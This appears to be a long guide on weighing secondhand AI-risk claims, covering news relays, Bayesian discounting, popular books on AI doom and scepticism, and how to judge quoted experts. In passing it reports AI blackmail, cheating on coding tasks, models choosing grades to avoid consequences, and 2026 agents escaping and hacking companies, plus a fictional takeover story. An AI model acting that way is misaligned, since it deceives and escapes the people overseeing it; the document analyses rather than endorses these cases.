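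The biggest difference is that AI warnings often aren't based on a paper. Sumner and colleagues could identify exaggerated press releases by comparing them with peer-reviewed articles. A warning about AI may begin in a company's blog post, a social media thread or an interview. Comparing the news with that source shows only whether the reporter copied it faithfully, and the source itself may be wrong, as the Royal Aeronautical Society's account of the drone was. The company may also be selling the system it describes. Sumner and colleagues blame much of the exaggeration they found on universities' competition and self-promotion, but a journal's reviewers have at least read the paper. Some AI companies publish a long technical report alongside the announcement, and a reader can then check the announcement against the report, as one would check a press release against a paper.

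Comparing a report with its source also can't show which risks journalists neglect. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that described harms from AI and were published between January 2022 and October 2024. About half covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and a third covered legal and rights-related risks such as privacy violations and discrimination. Existential risk appeared in 7.2 percent and environmental harm in 1.9 percent. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 percent of their articles, and left-leaning outlets in 6.8 percent. The sample ends almost two years before the resignations and warnings of September 2026, so existential risk may well make up a larger share of coverage now.

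In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers studied news from six countries and found that "socioeconomic and environmental" risks got the most coverage. This need not contradict their other finding, because this paper puts environmental damage in the same category as damage to jobs and the economy. Right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious use of AI, while left-leaning ones wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental risks. Someone who reads only one side's press will get a lopsided view of the dangers, even if every article is accurate.

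Both papers used a language model to sort the articles. In the 27-country study, the model's labels scored only 0.60 out of 1 overall on a standard measure of agreement with human coders, so the team kept only the six categories in which the model found at least 70 percent of the relevant cases. Paywalls and dead links also made most of the articles inaccessible, so the results describe free news better than subscription news.

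News can add to specialists' accounts of risk as well as simplify them. The 27-country team began with a list of risks drawn from government and company policies, and had to add 16 categories to cover what journalists were writing about, including existential risk and over-reliance on AI.

*AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,773 items about language models in health, taken from news, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit. The tone was mostly positive and became more so over two years. The risks mentioned were mostly about wrong information, and news and research press releases did better than TikTok and Reddit at mentioning risks. Few items explained that these models generate text instead of looking up facts.

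The Reuters Institute's 2018 report *An Industry-Led Debate* covers who was quoted in eight months of AI reporting by six British outlets. Industry supplied more sources than any other group, and the coverage often amplified companies' self-interested claims about what AI could do. Industry sources were mostly promoting products then. Some of the best-known warnings of extinction now come from people inside the AI companies, so a quote from industry is no longer a reliable sign of optimism.

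### How much a relayed warning should count

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that some AI risk is real, and an expert then issues a strong warning. The expert had an 80 percent chance of issuing it if the risk is real and a 20 percent chance if it is not, and would otherwise have said something weaker. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a credence on new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. A credence of 10 percent means odds of 10 to 90, or 1/9. The warning is four times likelier if the risk is real (0.80 / 0.20 = 4), so a reader who hears it directly multiplies the odds by four:

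1/9 × 4 = 4/9, which is a credence of 4/13, or about 31 percent.

Now suppose the reader learns of the warning from a news report. When the expert really gives the strong warning, the relay reports it 90 percent of the time. When the expert says something weaker, the relay still reports a strong warning 30 percent of the time. There are now two ways for a report of a strong warning to come about, and the reader has to add them up:

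- If the risk is real: 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.78
- If it is not: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.42

The report is only about 1.9 times (0.78 / 0.42) as likely if the risk is real as it is if the risk is not. It therefore raises the odds from 1/9 to about 0.21, and the credence from 10 percent to about 17 percent. That is about a third of the increase that the warning itself would have justified.

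In this example, nearly half of the relay's reports of strong warnings are inflated versions of something weaker. The expert gives a strong warning in only 26 percent of cases (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20), so the relay has many more weak statements to inflate than strong ones to report. A 30 percent rate of inflation is plausible. In the 2011 university sample, 39 percent of news stories about correlational studies claimed more than the paper did.

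Inflation lowers the reader's credence far more here than missed warnings do. If the relay never missed a strong warning but inflated as often as before, the credence would be about 18 percent instead of 17. If it still missed one in ten but inflated only 5 percent of weaker statements, the credence would be about 27 percent.

The example also shows how much a reader can learn from a few minutes spent checking the source. If the expert did give the strong warning, the reader's credence rises to 31 percent. If the expert said something weaker, it drops below 3 percent, because the expert would probably have spoken more strongly if the risk were real.

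All of this assumes that the content of a news report depends only on what the expert said. A reporter who asks other specialists whether the warning is sound, and drops the story if it isn't, adds evidence. The resulting report can be stronger evidence than the expert's statement alone.

### Opening the source

If the article doesn't link to the primary source, searching for a distinctive quoted phrase in quotation marks will often find it. The reader can then compare the event, time span, conditions and strength of the claim in the source with those in the article. In an interview, the question is also worth reading, because answering "Yes" to "Could it kill everyone?" is a much weaker statement than volunteering the same idea. In a paper or technical report, the limitations section is worth reading because news articles seldom include caveats.

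The headline is worth checking separately against the article. Adams and colleagues note that the reporter normally writes the text and a sub-editor writes the headline, which puts the headline one step further from the source. When the two disagree, the text is the better guide.

A good report also quotes someone who knows the subject, had no part in the work and has no stake in the company or campaign behind it. The quote should help readers judge whether the finding is sound, as "the models had no other way out in this test" does and "This is a wake-up call" does not. Time describes research by Albæk showing that journalists sometimes want an expert to back an angle they have already chosen, and they can try another if the first won't. An outsider who raises a reservation is therefore a better sign than one who only agrees. Dunwoody would like reporters to go further and say which claim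 has the most support among the scientists qualified to judge it, which would also protect readers from false balance. An article that quotes no outsider is best read as an announcement by whoever made the claim.

When the source is a group, one member's words may not represent it. Godler and colleagues give the example of Richard Goldstone, who led the United Nations inquiry into the Gaza fighting of 2008 and 2009 and later took back some of its central conclusions. Journalists declared the report unreliable, although other members of the inquiry strongly disagreed with him. Likewise, the signatories of an open letter on AI agreed to its text, while an interview with its organiser is evidence of what the organiser thinks.

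### Ten articles from one post

Axios, PinkNews, ZMINA and Outlook India all carried Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent. They were all reporting one man's estimate, though a reader who saw all four might mistake them for separate pieces of evidence.

Ten reports of one expert's strong warning can establish at most that the expert gave it, which would justify a credence of 31 percent in the calculation above. A reader who treated each report as separate evidence, multiplying the odds by 1.86 each time, would go from 10 percent to about 98 percent. Even if all ten reporters had phoned the expert to confirm the words, the figure should not exceed 31 percent. A second expert who reached the same view from separate evidence would raise the credence to 64 percent.

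Researchers who study the news have to make the same correction. The 2,257 news items in the trial by Adams and colleagues came from 312 press releases, and some were copies of one another. Bratton and colleagues explain the principle behind their statistical method for such data. If stories from the same press release always match, the extra stories add no information, so there are only as many observations as press releases. If the stories differ partly, each extra one counts as part of an observation.

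Readers can usually tell when articles share an origin because the articles contain the same quotation, cut at the same place, or credit the same outlet with phrases like "told Axios". A shared mistake is an even stronger clue, since two reporters working separately are unlikely to make the same one. Raw Story, for example, got the wrong deadline for Hubinger from Axios.

### When the source is closed

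A paywalled document is often available elsewhere. Many researchers post a free version of a paper on their own page or a public archive, and the abstract is nearly always free to read. Public libraries may subscribe to the newspaper or journal, and authors will often send a copy on request. If only the press release is available, readers can still use it to check whether the journalist added anything, though it may exaggerate the paper's findings. For a paywalled interview, other outlets' quotations can help if they include whole sentences, but a paraphrase of a paraphrase is of little use.

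Readers can't check a leaked memo or an anonymous insider's account for themselves, so they have to judge the reporter's work. An article is more reliable if the reporter has read the document, says so and quotes from it at length than if "people familiar with the matter" described it. If the company concerned disputes one detail, it has more or less conceded that the document exists, while "we don't comment on leaks" leaves the matter open. A report from another outlet adds confirmation if that outlet obtained the document independently, but not if it merely cites the first report.

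If none of this is available, the reader should keep discounting the claim because it was relayed, and stay nearer to 17 percent than to 31. Secrecy doesn't make a document more likely to be true, and outside experts have less chance to find its mistakes. If the document becomes public, the reader can compare the report with it then.

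## Reading a popular book about AI risk

Most popular books list their sources at the back, which makes them easier to check than a leaked memo. They also have room for a full argument, while a news report may have room for only one quotation. But often nobody has checked the book more carefully than the newspaper, though a reader could reasonably expect that somebody had.

### Who checks a book

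Publishing houses have never made fact-checking part of editing, according to Columbia Journalism Review. They spend most of their money on advances to authors, and they have better legal protection if accuracy is the author's job. Authors who want a fact-checker often pay for one themselves. Publishers Weekly's *How Book Publishers Can Combat Misinformation* (2024) describes the same hands-off approach. But practice varies. The Bookseller's *Carelessness rife in UK publishing fact-checking as concerns grow over workloads* quotes one author who reports always having had publishers' help with checking. It also quotes an editor at a small press who lacked the budget for full checks and made spot checks instead.

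Trade publishers don't require peer review, in which outside specialists judge a work before it is published. University presses usually send manuscripts to outside scholars, who judge the argument but rarely trace every figure to its source.

A book's author also controls which experts appear in it. Someone who follows the news for a month sees the choices of dozens of reporters, while someone who reads a single book may spend ten hours with one author's choices. The author decides which objections to answer and may answer them outside the book. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put many of their replies to critics in an online supplement to their book, so people who read only the printed copy miss part of the debate.

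### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, and Soares is its president. In their September 2025 book, they claim that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The claim is conditional and has no date. Kraus (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky and Soares aren't worried about any existing system and spend little time on when superintelligence might arrive.

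Changing Lanes' *Book Review* breaks the argument into five premises:

1. An AI trained to be generally capable will develop preferences of its own.
2. Those preferences will conflict with human values.
3. The AI will try to get rid of people in order to satisfy them.
4. It will succeed.
5. People can't learn to manage the danger by trial and error.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments must halt the development of more capable AI. Their conclusion depends on all five premises being true, so a reader can estimate its probability by multiplying the probabilities of the premises. If each premise is 80 percent likely, given that the earlier ones are true, the product is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Kraus recalls that Yudkowsky once told a journalist he had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. To support that figure, each premise would have to be about 99.9 percent likely, even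 if someone were certain to build superintelligence. But 33 percent would still be a terrible risk, and the product covers only this one route to catastrophe.

Much of the support for the premises comes from analogies. Evolution favoured humans who survived and reproduced, yet humans ended up craving ice cream, so training an AI to be helpful could also produce wants that nobody intended. Kraus answers that no engineer paused evolution to run tests and make changes. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) add in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that evolution can shape behaviour only through the genome, which holds far less information than a brain, while gradient descent, the method that trains AI models, adjusts every number in the network directly. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison, and children raised to think something is wrong usually come to think so. The three have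 a stake because they run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, but readers can assess this argument without trusting them.

Three chapters tell an invented, illustrative story about an AI called Sable, which escapes, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. Kraus finds the setting implausible because Sable can solve the still-unproved Riemann hypothesis when the story begins, yet its developers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects that an AI is behind the pandemic.

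The authors' online supplement lists real behaviour, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and regular cheating on coding tasks by an earlier Claude model. They see this behaviour as a sign of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are thoroughly human. Their point counts against the word "alien", but it is less reassuring than they suggest, because a very powerful system with ordinary human vices would also be dangerous.

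Critics who agree on little else dispute the fifth premise. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers can test their methods only on an AI too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must work on the first try on one that could. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp break between the two. They compare future AI systems to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They argue that developers could find and correct faults during a long intermediate period, as OpenAI did from one version of GPT to the next.

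Clara Collier makes much the same criticism in *More Was Possible*, although she takes the danger of superintelligent AI seriously. She argues that the "one try" claim depends on AI leaping rapidly from below human ability to far above it, and that the book covers this idea in only two sentences in its introduction. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments don't depend on such a leap. In a response on the page of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier answered that the book's story features an AI that overnight gains a new ability to escape.

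Yudkowsky and Soares argue against the idea that slow progress would help. If people enslaved baby dragons, they write, it wouldn't matter how slowly the dragons grew, because the adults would roast their owners in the end. The analogy holds only if young dragons give no useful warning of what adults will do. The disagreement is therefore more about whether weaker AI systems show the faults that would make stronger ones deadly than about the speed of progress.

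Both sides can cite events from 2026 as evidence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien recall that AI agents got loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet and began hacking other companies in July. The agents did things their makers had not intended, which fits the book's argument. But they were too weak to kill everyone, so developers got a warning and a chance to learn from it, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. The incidents don't show whether lessons learned from such agents will still work on a superintelligence.

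The reviewer at Changing Lanes thought the first premise was the weak one. The book's chapter on how AI comes to want things uses the example of a robotaxi that can find its way around any city. The reviewer objected that such a program could plan new routes without wanting anything, just as a chess program defends its queen without wanting anything. Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" only to mean that a machine behaves as if it wanted to win. The reviewer asks whether that is enough to make a machine resist being shut down or changed.

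When Changing Lanes republished the review, the reviewer said an Anthropic experiment had partly changed their mind. Models that learned a bad grade would lead to punishment for a transcript's author gave good grades about 74 percent of the time. When good grades led to punishment instead, the same models gave good grades to identical work 3 percent of the time. The reviewer concluded that the models were choosing grades based on the expected consequences, which is a step towards having a goal.

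Even many critical reviews of a book about AI risk would not show that specialists think the danger is imaginary. In the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill says the book's arguments were worse than he had expected, but he puts the existential risk from an AI takeover at 1 to 10 percent. In the same discussion, Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is less optimistic than MacAskill, but he also thinks the book fails to justify its main claim, that building superintelligence on current trends is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone. The post's author had read MacAskill's short critical review and come away thinking that he was fairly relaxed about AI.

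### Two sceptical books

In *AI Snake Oil* (Princeton University Press, 2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the term "AI" covers very different technologies, some of which work well and some of which hardly work at all. They most strongly criticize predictive AI, which companies sell as a way to foresee what individuals will do, such as who will commit a crime. One of their main pieces of evidence is a contest in which 160 teams of researchers used thousands of facts about each family to predict how children's lives would turn out. The best models did only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables.

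This is good evidence about predicting people's lives, but not much evidence about superintelligence. In their chapter on existential risk, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI becomes more general in stages, that society can respond at each one, and that people misusing AI are a bigger worry than AI acting by itself. Their case, like that of Yudkowsky and Soares, therefore depends on whether gradual progress leaves time for correction. Collier and Barnett and colleagues give reasons to think it does, and the dragon analogy is the reply. The break-ins of 2026 make it harder to separate misuse from AI acting by itself, since nobody had told the agents to attack those companies.

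In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call AI a marketing term and describe language models as machines that extrude text without understanding it. They think people who promise a machine utopia and people who fear a machine apocalypse both mistakenly believe that companies are creating minds. Their evidence comes from areas such as work, public services, journalism and art, where they find that employers and governments use poor automated systems to replace or control people.

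Those cases can show that companies exaggerate what they sell and that people suffer for it. To dismiss existential risk, Bender and Hanna also have to argue that because these systems don't understand, they can't become dangerous in that way. Specialists dispute the premise. Hinton, for example, has said in interviews that language models understand what they write. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premise, because the chess engine beats every human player whether or not it understands chess. Language models have also become more capable than the phrase "extruding text" suggests. Yudkowsky and colleagues note that in 2025 coding agents were already automating software tasks that take hours.

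The harms described in *The AI Con* could all be real even if Yudkowsky and Soares were right about superintelligence, so a reader doesn't have to accept one book entirely and reject the other.

### The water figure in *Empire of AI*

Readers can check a book's facts even when they can't judge its argument. Karen Hao wrote in *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical account of OpenAI and its industry, that a proposed Google data centre near Santiago, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the entire population of Cerrillos, about 88,000 people.

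Andy Masley, whom Undark (2025) describes as the head of an effective altruism organisation in Washington, noticed that this couldn't be right. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, Masley (2025) started from the calculation in Hao's endnote, which gave Cerrillos's water use in 2019 as 5,097,946 litres. Dividing that by 88,000 people and 365 days gives 0.16 litres per person a day, less than a glass of water for drinking, washing and everything else. Masley suspected that the figure was actually in cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres.

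| | As first printed | With the right unit |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre, litres a year (169 a second) | 5,329,584,000 | 5,329,584,000 |
| Residents of Cerrillos, litres in 2019 | 5,097,946 | 5,097,946,720 |
| Litres per resident per day | 0.16 | 159 |
| Data centre's use divided by residents' use | 1,045 | 1.045 |

Hao had tried to check the figure. She told Masley that it came from the local water agency's response to a freedom of information request, and that it had seemed strange to her too. Her Chilean collaborator had asked the agency whether it had confused the units, but got no answer. Journalists and organisations who had followed the story then confirmed the number, though their agreement added no evidence if they had got it from the same agency. Four fact-checkers also worked on the book, which had been out for six months and had been recommended by several major newspapers and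 magazines before Masley's post.

After Masley's questions, Hao and her collaborator rechecked the agency's document and found that it had indeed used the wrong unit. Hao (2025) published the correction on 17 December, thanked Masley and took full responsibility for not checking the number against common sense. In the corrected sentence, she writes that the data centre could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos.

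Masley had put the error at a factor of 4,500, not 1,000, because he expected the centre to use about a fifth of the maximum 169 litres a second that Google could draw. Another Google data centre with a similar permit had used about that share. Hao kept the maximum because there is no agreed discount and companies sometimes ask for more water later. A reader can therefore treat the factor of 1,000 as settled and the rest as a dispute about forecasting. Masley also slipped when he converted 3.8 million litres a day into 1.767 billion a year. The correct figure is 1.387 billion.

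Hao corrected a second passage. She had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The study she cited gave that range for withdrawal, which includes water that power plants take from a river and put back. Its estimate for consumption, in the next sentence, was about a tenth as large.

The correction was then misreported. The bestselling book's figure for the residents' water use was wrong by a factor of 1,000, and its figure for the data centre never changed. But the introduction to a podcast by Bateman and Masley (2026) says the book "overestimated AI's water use by one thousand times".

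The error shows that fact-checkers can miss an impossible number, and it justifies extra care with the book's other statistics, especially the surprising ones. It doesn't show how often the book is wrong, because Masley checked the passages on water, a subject he knew well. His results are little evidence about the accuracy of chapters based on interviews or company documents. Hao's endnote made it possible to find the mistake, and a book without notes might contain more errors that nobody notices.

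### When a book is easy to read

A clear, lively book can make readers overconfident, an effect psychologists have measured with shorter texts. Lisa Scharrer and three colleagues studied it in *When science becomes too easy* (2017). *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) reports that 73 German adults had to advise an imaginary friend on health claims, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. They read four real articles, one for each claim, with two from the popular press and two from publications for experts.

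After reading a popular article, people agreed more with its claim, felt surer of their own judgement and felt less need to ask an expert. The researchers suggest that simple accounts give "the impression of having already obtained a fairly complete picture" (quoted in Times Higher Education, *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*). The experiment used real articles, which differ in more than difficulty, so it can't show on its own that ease was the cause. But an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found a similar result with texts that differed only in whether they used technical terms or everyday words.

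Psychologists call this the easiness effect, and knowing about it may not be enough to prevent it. In *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025) showed 179 people animated summaries of research. The plain-language versions seemed more credible and left viewers more confident that they could evaluate the study. Some viewers first watched a video meant to counteract the bias, but it made no difference. In earlier studies the paper reviews, telling readers that a topic was complex or controversial weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

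The effect also depends on what readers already believe. In *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021) tested 43 students who were convinced that humans cause climate change. Easy texts had an advantage only when they agreed with that belief. If AI books work the same way, readers should be most on guard with books that support what they already believe, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's for someone who fears AI, or Bender and Hanna's for someone who thinks it is all hype. However, nobody in these experiments read a whole book, which might show readers how complicated the subject is or make them feel like experts.

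### A survey at a Harvard book talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how a book's argument affects people's views. It reports how 89 people answered the same survey before and after Soares presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, for about 35 more, and then took questions from the audience. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study.

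Survey respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved up by one, from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent. Describing this as a rise from 50 to 70 percent, the midpoints of those ranges, makes the change sound larger than it was. The average rose by about six percentage points, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

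Newcomers' views changed most. Of the 15 people who said they had known a little about the subject, nine gave a higher answer afterwards and none gave a lower one. Their confidence also rose more than any other group's. None of the ten self-described experts gave a higher answer, and two gave a lower one. Ten people are too few to settle much, since zero in ten is compatible with up to about 26 percent of such experts raising their answers.

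The audience had chosen to come to a talk with an alarming title and was far more worried than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5 percent. Some people may also have felt they were expected to show more concern after the talk. The survey can't show how the general public would react or whether the effect lasted a week.

Kestin and Soares interpret the rise in confidence as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. They may be right, but the easiness effect would also make newcomers feel surer after a clear presentation. Readers can't tell from the survey which explanation is correct, because it measured opinions and not what people had understood.

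Newcomers who hear a good argument have reason to change their minds, but a skilled speaker for the other side might have moved them just as far in the opposite direction. The probability a reader assigns to a claim about AI risk before opening a book should equal the average of the probabilities she might reasonably assign after reading it, each weighted by how likely she thinks it is. If she already knows that the book will leave her more worried whatever the truth is, her increased worry reflects the author's skill rather than the risk from AI.

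### Before settling on a credence

Before starting a book, readers benefit from writing down how likely they think a specific event is within a specific time span. Without this record, they can't tell later how far the book has moved them.

The most useful habit while reading is to separate reported facts, arguments and forecasts. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its supplement report that a Claude model cheated on coding tasks, argue that training a mind to succeed also trains it to want things, and forecast that everyone will die. Readers can look up the fact and check the argument for gaps. The forecast can't be more certain than the arguments that support it, however many correct facts appear alongside it.

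The reader can then check three facts in the notes. If a tenth of a book's notes are wrong, three picked at random will include at least one mistake only 27 percent of the time (1 − 0.9³). If half are wrong, the chance is 88 percent. So three random checks will usually expose a very unreliable book but miss occasional errors in an ordinary one. It is better to choose facts the argument depends on, starting with any number that seems astonishing. For each one, the reader can see whether the note leads to a primary source, read the sentences around the cited passage, and convert big totals into amounts per person. The first two steps would have caught Hao's confusion of withdrawal with consumption, and the third would have caught her thousandfold error.

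To find the step on which the argument depends, a reader can read two critical reviews by people who disagree with each other. If critics as different as Collier and Barnett and colleagues object to the same step, it is probably a real weak point and not just something one side dislikes. The reader can then check how many pages the author gives to that step.

The last thing to read is the strongest opposing work. *AI Snake Oil* and *The AI Con* both came out before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so neither contains a reply to it. A reader who has just finished Yudkowsky and Soares will find a more direct reply in Collier or Kraus, or in Barnett and colleagues. A reader who began with one of the sceptical books should read Yudkowsky and Soares themselves, because a critic's summary is another secondhand account of the argument.

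## Deciding whether a quoted expert deserves trust

Even a reader who has studied both sides may find that two well-informed people contradict each other. Goldman calls this the novice/two-expert problem. Experts can check a colleague's claims against their own knowledge. Novices have no opinions on the subject, or none they trust enough to use, so they have to judge the people instead, as jurors do when each side in a trial calls its own expert witness.

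Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could help: how the experts perform in argument, whether other experts agree with them, how people able to judge their competence rate them, what interests and biases they have, and how often they have been right before. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposed similar tests in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). She asks whether speakers have the relevant expertise, are honest, and respond to evidence and criticism. She thinks ordinary citizens can apply these tests with a web search.

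### Performance in argument

Much of what experts say in a debate is esoteric, Goldman's word for statements that only other experts can check. A novice can't tell whether the experts' rebuttals are correct, but can still see who rebuts whom. If one expert rebuts every point her opponent makes and the opponent never rebuts hers, that suggests she knows the subject better. Goldman counts this as some evidence that she is right.

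He warns that speed and fluency are much weaker signs, because a coached witness has them too. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further and expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a real expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater.

Anderson's test of responsiveness partly avoids this problem, because readers can apply it to written work, where nobody has to be quick. They can look up the best-known objection to an expert's view and see whether the expert has answered it or just kept repeating the claim. Hao did well by this standard when she had her water figure rechecked, published a correction and thanked her critic. Silence is harder to interpret. An expert who ignores a critic may have no answer or may think the criticism isn't worth answering, just as biologists don't answer every creationist. Readers can then check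 whether anyone else on the same side has replied.

News reports often give readers nothing to test in this way, since a short quotation usually contains a conclusion without the argument for it. A long interview or an exchange of essays is more useful.

### Credentials and colleagues

Degrees, jobs and prizes are the easiest evidence to look up. Goldman treats them as a kind of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. Levy describes Anderson's scale as ranking people with doctorates above those with master's degrees, active researchers above those who only hold a doctorate, and winners of major grants and awards higher still.

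The scale helps expose impostors, but in long disputes both sides have eminent supporters. Levy's example is Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who allied himself with the organised campaigns to cast doubt on mainstream science. Agreement among many experts is stronger evidence than one person's prizes, provided the experts didn't just copy one another. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so a thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own word.

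An expert's credentials may also be in the wrong field. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts who judge questions outside their field. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ball makes a similar complaint about two AI researchers who won Nobel Prizes. He says that Hinton's claims about AI and consciousness dismay cognitive scientists, and that drug developers are also unhappy when Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so.

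It is hard to tell whether an expert is trespassing on another field when the boundaries between fields are unclear. Levy mentions William Happer, a physicist who denies that people are changing the climate. Another philosopher had classed Happer as a trespasser, but climate science relies on physicists. The boundaries are even less clear for extinction through AI, which no settled discipline covers.

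Readers can split a quoted expert's claim into parts and check whether the expert's research bears on each one. Geoffrey Hinton's research makes him well worth hearing on how neural networks learn and what larger ones might be able to do. But a forecast of extinction also depends on whether governments would step in, and his research gives him no special insight into that.

### Track records

Goldman thinks past success may be the best evidence a novice can get. In 2001 only specialists could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the city will be able to see whether it happens. Laypeople can therefore confirm that someone was right about something only an expert could have known at the time. They can then also somewhat trust the people this expert trained or recommends.

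It is harder to decide which of an expert's successes are relevant. Levy points out that when newly fitted brake pads work, the customer learns that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, a researcher whose AI models work has shown that she can build them, but this is much weaker evidence that she can foresee their effects on the world. Her past forecasts would be better evidence, if anyone has scored them.

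In some subjects, experts' track records can't be scored. Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* quotes Sarah McGrath's observation that experts are easiest to identify when there is an independent and uncontroversial way to tell who gets things right, and that morality has none. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls such subjects "cognitive islands", where only people with good judgement can recognise it in others. People who start with poor judgement will therefore tend to choose poor advisers, who then make their judgement worse.

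The risk of extinction through AI is partly a subject of this kind, because nobody would survive to confirm a correct forecast. But people who expect a catastrophe usually also expect earlier events that outsiders can check, such as models working around their instructions or breaking out of test environments. An expert who predicted the break-ins of 2026 deserves to be taken seriously, but could still be wrong that such misbehaviour will be fatal.

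### Advisers or authorities

Once readers find an expert who seems better than the rest, they still have to decide how far to follow that person. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's word should replace a person's own reasons on the matter, because anyone who overrules a more reliable source will make more mistakes. She cites experiments with a light that flashes green 75 percent of the time and red otherwise. Rats bet on green every time, so they are right 75 percent of the time. People try to match the pattern by betting on green three times in four, and are right only about 63 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625).

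Lackey wants people to treat experts as advisers, whose testimony is one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. She rejects Zagzebski's view that people should set aside their other reasons and follow the expert. If a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, the patient should refuse, but she can see that the advice is absurd only by comparing it with other things she knows. Following an expert except when the advice is highly doubtful would work better than following the expert every time. Without her own reasons, the patient also couldn't choose between two authorities who disagree.

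Advisers should be able to explain their claims. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer purely because a competent colleague told her so. The diagnosis is correct, but the oncologist can't answer questions about it. A researcher who gives a reporter a probability of extinction that she picked up from colleagues is in the same position. Readers can sometimes discover this from a longer interview in which someone asks her how she got the number.

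Lackey also argues that laypeople can tell who explains clearly, listens well and keeps an open mind, even when they can't tell who is right. That is true, but a clear and sympathetic adviser may still be mistaken, and in Scharrer's experiments easy texts made readers overconfident. Lackey's view helps more in deciding how to use an expert's testimony than in choosing the expert.

### Levy's case against the tests

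Levy would stop trying to solve the problem. He accepts that people use Goldman's tests and that the tests screen out some bad sources, but he thinks that applying them in persistent disputes takes expertise that novices lack. For instance, when critics accuse climate sceptics of taking industry money, the sceptics reply that climate scientists depend on grants. A novice would need to know a great deal about how the field works to judge which money distorts research more. The tobacco industry made such judgements harder by funding genuine research into rarer causes of lung cancer. Levy concludes that novices who use the tests to settle a live dispute are trespassing too, and with less knowledge than a trespassing expert has.

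On Levy's account, the tests only extend trust that people already have. A Fox News viewer and a New York Times reader may each see an expert's institution mentioned and reasonably assume that their outlet has picked someone reliable. If they end up with opposite beliefs, it is because they began by trusting different outlets, and checking credentials more carefully wouldn't change that. Levy would rather improve the institutions that vouch for experts. He compares them to the trade associations and stock exchanges that developed when buyers could no longer rely on knowing the seller.

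Levy's argument is strongest where well-funded campaigns have spent years imitating expertise. Many people quoted about AI have no such campaign behind them, and a few minutes of searching might have exposed some of the invented experts in British newspapers. Levy also assumes that the reader wants to know which side is right. A reader can more easily find out which of a speaker's claims are about things the speaker was in a position to know. Goldman's jurors do this when they ask whether a witness was at the scene, and a reader can ask the same about an AI company's employee without understanding machine learning.

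### Jacob Coxon as a witness

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he was leaving the AI industry. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, reports that the seven-paragraph post had 104 million views by the next day.

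Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself. As Stanciuc points out, Coxon called their safety work inadequate for the pressure it operates under, not fake. Coxon also said that researchers see the dangers but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

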